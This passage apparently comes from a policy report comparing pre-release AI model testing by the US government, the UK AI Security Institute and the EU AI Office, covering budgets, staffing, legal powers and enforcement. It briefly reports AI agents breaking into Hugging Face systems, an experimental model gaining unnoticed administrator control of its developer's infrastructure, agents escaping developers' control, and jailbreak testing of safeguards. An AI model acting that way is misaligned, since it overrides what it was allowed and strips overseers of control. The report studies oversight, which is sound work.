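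The legal basis was also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review essay calls the export rules "a strained fit" for such an order. The Commerce Department office that enforces them has said that potential access to a controlled output does not count as releasing it. A category covering the trained models themselves would have provided a clearer basis, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that created one.

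OpenAI was next, two weeks later, although it had promised in early June to comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On June 26 the company confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government (Stratfor, 2026, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*). Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The restricted rollout lasted two weeks.

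GPT-5.6 does not fit well with Sacks's account of the order. He expected incremental versions to escape review, and the model's name suggests it was one, although it may still have been a large advance in hacking ability. Government officials were also still approving customers after the first organizations got the model. De Mooy concludes from the episode that nobody had defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out.

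Both holds were shorter than 30 days. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost a tool that some of them had already built into their work. A review before release might have avoided that disruption if the testers had found the jailbreak.

The holds also explain why critics from different political camps say the process amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes it as "voluntary" in name only. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than under Biden. A developer may refuse a review, but it knows the government can cut off a released model with little warning. Earlier in the year, the administration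 had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

Some people doubt that formal licensing would be better. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the order tries to avoid the "deeply concerning implications" of a mandatory system, but he also warned that the administration should not use the order to punish companies for political or other arbitrary reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, similarly worries that officials could use the partnerships to press companies into changes that serve the president's political aims. The June holds show that this risk exists even without a licensing power.

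### The August framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the framework by its deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. An official said the White House did not have to broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified". Only a select group of companies would know the details, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

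The public knows about the framework from people who attended the briefings, who had to rely on memory because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document. According to Mills, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

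Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, since an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, and it fits Sacks's aim of avoiding delays. But it leaves less time to fix problems. Changes are expensive once a company has finished training and set a launch date, and the government cannot require them.

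The review excludes open models, and a longer window would not fix that. Review before release would be especially useful for these models because once one is published, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. But reviewing only American open models would leave Chinese ones free to spread, and the administration wants American models to compete with them.

Mills reported in September that the framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. In July, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review shortly before launch, whether 30 or 90 days long, comes too late to prevent that kind of accident.

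### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, the first model it rated as having a critical level of hacking ability. Altman said the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the review productive. He told reporters that officials had not asked for changes to the company's safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

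That outcome could mean that the safeguards were good, that the officials had too little time to find a weakness, or that they examined only what the model could do and not how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI has not said how long the review lasted. The White House briefed companies on the framework on August 4, and Astra went to its first customers 30 days later, on September 3. A full 30-day review under the finished framework was therefore possible only if it began on the day of the briefing.

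In the next stage, OpenAI gave Astra to selected businesses and to approved participants in its cyber defense program, who could use it to look for software flaws. It planned to open the model to developers and paying ChatGPT users within days. Vetted organizations had GPT-5.6 for two weeks at this stage, although it is less capable at hacking than Astra. If the trusted-partner stage is supposed to give defenders a head start on repairs, a few days is hardly enough.

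During internal testing, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately. Like the Hugging Face attack, this happened inside the company, before any release that a government review could delay.

OpenAI imposed the next hold itself, announcing on September 28 that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems said in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior. A developer holding back its own model has no 30-day limit and can use everything it knows about the model, but the hold depends on its willingness to give up sales.

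### What the secrecy hides

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Without it, outsiders cannot establish:

- how capable a model must be to need a review, and which models have had one
- when the 30 days begin, and whether officials can extend them
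- how many people do the testing, and in which agencies
- what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result
- how the government chooses trusted partners, and whether a developer may share a covered model with a foreign government

The last point matters to testing institutes abroad, such as UK AISI. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations had early access by August, without published criteria. They can start fixing flaws before everyone else and gain a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait.

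Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train models on it, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would lose their meaning. Foreign governments could also learn what the NSA considers difficult. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government should still publish the number, length and outcome of reviews while keeping its technical findings secret. She points out that export controls on encryption worked similarly for decades. The government published the key lengths that triggered the controls but kept its assessment methods classified.

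The missing figures would also help settle the dispute over whether the window should be 30 or 90 days. If most reviews finish in two weeks, the cut did little harm. If testers often run out of time, Congress would need to know whether the window is too short or the staff too small, because it could fund more staff without delaying any release.

### Proposals to make review mandatory

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days for its review and could get 30 more. It would test whether a model could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally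 have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model.

If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. De Mooy also favors release by default, because it prevents officials from blocking a model simply by not finishing the review. The rule makes staffing much more important, because an agency with too few testers would lose its power over a model, even a dangerous one, when time ran out. Under the opposite default, the shortage would hurt developers instead, since their models would wait until someone was free to test them. US drug reviewers' habit of approving medicines just before their deadlines suggests that a deadline may also affect the decisions themselves.

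Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would give the government a narrower power. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The government could no longer shut down a model by administrative order, as it did in June. It would also need skilled testers and lawyers to collect convincing evidence quickly.

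Neither proposal is law. On December 3, administration officials met the companies that had signed the voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones announced that day concerned the 30-day review.

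## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded testing institute in the world, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Like the US center, it depends on developers' consent. Its funding has paid for tests that developers credit in their own safety reports, but did not stop the White House from asking OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute.

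### From a taskforce to a multi-year settlement

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That spring the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on frontier models and later put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute.

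The AI Security Institute hired quickly. Between October 2023 and early February 2024, it recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, took on 23 researchers and began testing unreleased models.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* describes a new focus on cyberattacks, crime and weapons, with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a partner. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than it sounded, because the institute still studies whether models behave as intended, whether people can keep control of them and how models influence opinions.

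Published figures for the institute's funding range from £66 million to £360 million, mainly because they cover different periods. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million per financial year. The government's 2025 Spending Review allocated it £240 million as part of £2 billion for a national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That review set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets for four. The institute buys both labor and equipment, so the £240 million probably combines both kinds of budget, which would fit £66 million a year.

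The £360 million in The Star's report of May 2026 is harder to explain. The taskforce's £100 million and the £240 million settlement add up to £340 million, so the figure is probably a total since 2023 that includes money for future years. It must be a coincidence that the settlement plus the £120 million the government added in October 2026 also comes to £360 million, since the newspaper published its figure five months before that announcement. All these sums are allocations, not audited spending.

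HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The institute's annual budget will rise to about £106 million if the money covers three years, or £126 million if it covers two. The industry association techUK notes in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that its budget submission had asked for an increase. British technology companies, like OpenAI in the United States, want the government to spend more on testing their products, or at least their suppliers' products.

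### Six, eight or 48 times the US center's budget

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that exchange rate, £66 million is about $89 million. The ratio to the US center's budget then depends on which figures go into it:

| British figure | US figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million a year | $10 million appropriation | 8.9 |
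| £66 million a year | $11 million, NIST's own figure for the center | about 8 |
| £60 million a year (£240 million over four years) | $10 million appropriation | about 8 |
| £66 million a year | $15 million, including half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
| £66 million a year | $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 | 3.2 |
| £360 million over several years | $10 million for one year | 48 |

Transformer's "almost six times" is the 5.9 in the table. AP's one-eighth could come from either of the two calculations that give about eight, or from rounding. The exchange rate has much less effect. At $1.30 to the pound instead of $1.34, the first ratio would fall from 8.9 to 8.6.

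A reader could mistakenly calculate a ratio of 48 because The Star mentions the £360 million and the US center's $10 million in the same sentence, but only the $10 million is an annual figure.

The ratio of 5.9 is the better measure of what each office can spend this year, and the ratio of 8.9 is the better measure of their permanent funding. UK AISI has more than three times the center's staff and at most about twice as much money per person. Higher pay is unlikely to explain much of the difference per person, because the top salary for most of the institute's staff, £145,000 (about $195,000), is close to the ceiling of the general US civil service scale. More of the extra money probably goes on computing, outside research and contractors. For example, the institute can award more than £15 million in grants.

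### Staff and pay

The Star puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, but the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff or used an older number. A rough guess for the total is 120 to 200, which would fit both the institute's description and Transformer's comparison with a US center of a few dozen people.

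The institute recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, interim director until 2026, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors by late November, when they wrote a public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

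Hiring from the industry creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth, now the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few public servants give up that much, but a researcher who leaves a developer for the institute may face a similar choice over unsold shares, with less money at stake.

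The pay scale appears in a summer 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026):

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 |
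| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance lifts pay above the usual level for civil servants and makes up almost half of the salary at the top. The post is also outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists because, according to the advertisement, it requires technical expertise in frontier AI. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. At level 7, this is about £21,600 a year, roughly half what it would be on the full £145,000.

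The institute could afford to pay more. If 100 technical staff were all at level 7, their salaries and pension contributions would cost £16.7 million, a quarter of the £66 million budget. Doubling their salaries would add £14.5 million. But the institute could not match what the companies pay. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and paying 100 people £1 million each would cost more than the entire budget. Within those limits, pay depends more on what the government considers acceptable for public servants than on the size of the budget.

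### How the institute hires

British law normally requires the civil service to choose staff on merit after an open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, allows exceptions such as temporary appointments and secondments, in which a person works for the government while still employed elsewhere. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay, and cite a commission account of urgent, specialist recruitment. The institute's job advertisement mentions secondments, but the post was open to anyone, and the selection process included a work test and four interviews.

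Security clearance limits whom the institute can hire. The advertised post required a level of vetting for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, and Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams, is an American who came after studying at Harvard. Still, the residency rule makes it harder to recruit directly from San Francisco, where much of the relevant experience is.

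It is unclear how long recruits stay. Some described the job to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which implies that steady turnover is planned. Kratsios has the same idea for the US center. To help offset the lower pay, the institute offers time to publish, research without pressure to make a product, and early access to models from several companies. Researchers at a single developer rarely get to examine a competitor's unreleased system.

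Staff also have priority access to public supercomputers, which they share with other researchers. The government is spending more than £1.5 billion on these machines, separately from the £66 million. The supercomputers are most useful for experiments on open-weight models and for developing safety methods, but less useful for testing closed models, which stay on the developers' servers.

### What the money has bought

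By December 2025 the institute had evaluated over 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). At about 15 models a year, a £66 million budget comes to £4.4 million ($5.9 million) per model. The US center could spend at most $500,000 on each of 20 models. The British figure overstates the cost of a test, since the budget also pays for grants and research into safeguards, but the institute still has much more money for long tests and repeated attempts.

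The institute's best-known tests measure how well a model can attack a computer network. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute found that the new models could complete it much faster.

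A long chain of steps tests a model's reliability more severely than a set of separate exercises. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step and no retries would complete all 32 steps on only about 19% of attempts. At 99% a step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly increase the completion rate. The 20-hour length is also useful because METR regards its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. But a practice network is easier to attack than one with alert defenders, so finishing the chain does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

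The results also depend on the computing budget. In a July 2026 briefing, the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This difficulty, which Epoch AI also met with the Erdős problems, is one of the clearer reasons for a testing institute to want more money.

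Another team tries to get past models' safeguards. It needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. For some kinds of request, however, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Some safeguards have therefore improved a great deal, though this comparison does not show how much the institute's advice contributed.

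OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute in their safety reports with finding vulnerabilities. This is some outside evidence of its work, since a developer has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. But the reports' credits do not establish how serious the flaws were.

The institute also tests for abilities that matter over a longer period. On its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In 2025 it also published a study finding that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Because this work isn't tied to one release, a smaller office would probably drop it first when a new model arrived.

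Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. The British budget therefore pays for part of other countries' testing.

With more than 100 technical staff, the institute probably has enough people to test a year's model releases. If each model takes 120 person-weeks, the invented figure from the earlier example, 100 people working 46 weeks a year could test 38 models. If half of them did research, the rest could still test 19. The constraint is then whether and when developers hand over their models.

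### Seventeen days without early access

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. An unnamed US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

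According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organizations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The White House withdrew its request by October 11, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph story relayed in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models: Report* (2026) adds that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. The gap was probably longer, because de Zoete had told a parliamentary committee about the missing Anthropic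 model earlier in September.

The interruption ended because a minister persuaded the White House, and no increase in the institute's budget would have prevented it. The £120 million came two weeks later and will pay for more testers and computing, but it gives the institute no right of access to the next model.

In his letter to the committee, de Zoete argued that the institute's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. On this view, companies give the institute access because its work is useful to them. Its skilled attackers look for weaknesses at public expense, and the company can fix what they find before criminals notice. The institute's access to Mythos Preview in April supports this view, since Anthropic could have limited testing to American agencies and private firms. The need to be useful is also a reason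 to spend on good staff, because a developer would gain little from a weak tester.

But usefulness persuades only developers, and in September their government objected. Even willing developers decide what the testers see. The Star reports that the institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained and created, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Perhaps companies explain some of their methods but not the details of training. The institute cannot require them to share either.

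A tester that relies on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass them. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is reasonable for a finding about biological weapons, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the institute is ever too lenient with the companies it tests.

To make the institute less dependent on early access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help set standards for private testing firms and lead research on ways to verify what AI systems are doing. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. The October budget may add to that risk by creating new employers for the same specialists. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), these include a £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory and a £40 million unit to investigate incidents caused by AI agents.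 OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money.

### Proposals for legal powers

The government has moved slowly toward legislation. In August, Narayan said he would consider rules requiring testing before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. By September the government had still not listed a bill on frontier AI. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

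Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop their release. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. UK AISI would continue to provide the technical evidence.

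A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would work less well against another request from the White House, because most leading developers are American and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments could delay its British release. The committee acknowledges that most of these developers are outside British jurisdiction.

Separating the regulator from the institute would let researchers keep their working relationship with developers while other officials handled enforcement. But companies might share less with the institute if its findings could lead to a ban. H.R. 9363, the bill on the US center, would avoid that problem by prohibiting regulatory use of shared information, but the British regulator would have to act on what the institute found. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to understand the evidence, and it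 would be recruiting from the same small group of people as the institute.

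## The EU AI Office

Unlike UK AISI, the EU AI Office has the legal right to examine frontier models, but it has far fewer technical staff. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department. When its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, it had about 145 employees, roughly half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and fined none of them.

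### What the Commission can demand

The powers escalate in steps, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

- The Office can require a developer to hand over technical documents, summaries of its training data and other evidence that it is meeting its obligations.
- If that evidence is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
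- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- The Commission can fine the developer up to the 3% ceiling, which for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

A developer can also settle. The Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it demands access or corrective measures, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding and close the matter. This suits a small office because it does not have to prove an infringement. But a developer will offer much less if it doubts that the Office has enough staff to pursue a case to the end.

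The Office saves some effort through a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers an agreed way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta refused and X signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, so the Office can concentrate on those companies.

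### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted around 85 employees, of whom about 30 worked on the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*). By autumn 2025 the total had passed 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

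The best official figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who told a member of the European Parliament in spring 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In August an unnamed Commission official put the total at about 145 (Dagens PS, *EU blir världens AI-polis*).

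Higher totals probably include people the Commission has not yet hired. At the end of July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people. Adding them to the 125 still listed on the European Commission's *European AI Office* web page in May gives about 163, and adding them to 145 gives 183. But in a July call for applicants, the European Commission (2026) estimated that about 40 jobs would open in the Office "over the year 2027". AP's 38 are probably the same posts, in which case the Office will not fill most of them until well into 2027.

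The total is also a poor measure of enforcement capacity, because four of the Office's six units do other work, such as promoting robotics and the use of AI in health care. The two units that enforce the AI Act, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, had 71 people in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Counts of the safety unit vary a little. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, a researcher quoted in Dagens PS estimated about 35, and Virkkunen's figure is "over 40". Vacancies or support staff could explain the difference.

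The Commission has not said exactly how many technical specialists the Office has. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which means more than 20 people. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in 2024, though some of them may work in other units. A reasonable guess is 25 to 40 specialists in total. UK AISI already had about 90 technical staff in August 2025. It told Transformer it employed around 250 people in total, which is above the range implied by its other published figures.

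### Why hiring is slow

The Office recruits under the Commission's general staff rules, which set its pay. Job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. The top of that range is about 60% of UK AISI's highest salary, although the gap in take-home pay is smaller because EU employees pay very little tax. Both salaries are far below what frontier developers pay, and the Office, unlike UK AISI, has no exemption that would let it offer more.

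The new jobs are also temporary. An advertisement for one of them, the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), offers an "AC3b" contract in function group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract staff. EU rules limit such contracts to six years. The 2027 posts for technology specialists, lawyers and operations specialists are in the same group, and those for paralegals are one group lower. Six years is long enough to investigate a company and defend a fine in court, but an engineer with a permanent offer elsewhere may still turn the job down.

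Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that recruitment at the Office takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Senior posts took even longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the following autumn the Office still had no adviser and no head of its safety unit. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, was in the adviser post by the end of July 2026.

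Applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out most people who have worked at American or British developers. Officials also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which narrows the choice further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is an unwritten political wish and not a formal rule. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that Europe has few such experts and that many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. At least two members of the Office moved to UK AISI in 2025.

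A bigger budget would do little about most of these problems. It would pay for more posts, but with the same salaries and open to the same small group of people. The Commission would have to ask for an exemption from its staff rules to change the salaries or widen eligibility.

### The budget and outside evaluators

Transformer gives the Office's budget as €46.5 million ($55 million), citing the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It compares this with the £100 million that Britain gave its taskforce in 2023, so both are probably starting sums, not annual budgets. The €46.5 million may also exclude salaries, because the Commission usually pays its staff from a general administrative budget. Dividing it by the number of employees or comparing it with UK AISI's £66 million a year would therefore be misleading.

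The Office can contract out some of the work for which it cannot hire experts. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to help it assess general-purpose models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

Developers, however, are responsible for most of the testing. The AI Act requires a company with a very capable model to have external experts test it, as Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office then has to judge whether those experts were independent and their tests good enough, which takes far less work than repeating the tests. But the developer chooses the experts, and Christoph notes that few independent evaluators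 are qualified to assess a frontier model. If the Office wants a second opinion, the best candidates may have already worked for the company.

### The case for 160 staff

Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement of the AI Act, concluded that the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work it will face. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. Dagens PS reports that the work will probably take more than 150 people. Voss wanted over 200 in the two AI Act units by the end of 2025, because the Commission had promised that many for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These estimates only weakly support one another, since they come from people who favor strict enforcement and may have read each other's work.

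The figure of 160 can be checked against the earlier testing example, in which a full test of one model takes 120 person-weeks and a tester works 46 weeks a year. If 25 of the 71 people in the two units are technical, they make up about 35% of the staff. The table assumes that this share stays the same and that technical staff spend all their time testing.

| People in the two units | Technical staff | Models fully tested per year |
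|---|---|---|
| 71, summer 2026 | 25 | 10 |
| 111, with 40 more posts | 39 | 15 |
| 160, Pour Demain's minimum | 56 | 21 |
| 200, Voss's proposal | 70 | 27 |

If developers release 20 frontier models a year, Pour Demain's number is about right for an office that tests every model itself, which the law does not require. If the Office only checked the developers' own evidence, at 20 person-weeks per model, nine people could cover all 20 releases. The right number therefore depends mostly on how much the Office trusts what developers submit. It could also change a lot by 2030, since tests may take longer as models improve, while software may do more of the work.

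The target of 160 staff is realistic. The number of people working on the AI Act rose from about 30 in December 2024 to 71 in the summer of 2026, or by roughly 25 a year. At that rate, the two units would reach 160 in early 2030. But the Commission would have to keep hiring at the same pace for more than three years, and its published plans extend only to the 40 posts in 2027.

The Commission responds to such criticism by saying that the Office is growing and does not work alone. It cites ENISA, the new scientific adviser and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Besides giving advice, the panel can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Office can then evaluate the model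 without first finding the developer's documents insufficient, and it can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

These experts add knowledge that the Office could hardly hire at its salaries, but little labor. Assuming each works one day a month, the panel would supply 720 days of work a year, about as much as three full-time employees. National authorities can also ask for its help. The panel is most useful for deciding which models to worry about and whether a developer's argument makes sense. Running a thousand test attempts and reading the transcripts still requires permanent staff.

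### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it got its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents developers in dealings with the Office.

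One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor a model after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. A small staff can do this second kind of enforcement well, because anyone can see whether a summary is missing. The safety questions were just as easy to send, but judging the answers takes technical skill. In early November, more than two months after the requests were sent, Virkkunen said the Office was still analyzing the answers.

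The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which made them sound optional. According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request unanswered when the Office is supervising a finished product such as a chatbot, but it risks a fine if it replies with misleading information. The Office's power over the models themselves comes from a different article of the law, which allows it to require the documents it asks for.

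The next requests followed a series of accidents. On October 9 Virkkunen convened the scientific panel to discuss cases in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, including an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On November 6 the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

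Developers must report serious incidents to the Office, and Virkkunen said they had. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A larger staff could follow up reports faster but could not find incidents the developer had missed. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which may uncover more incidents at very little cost.

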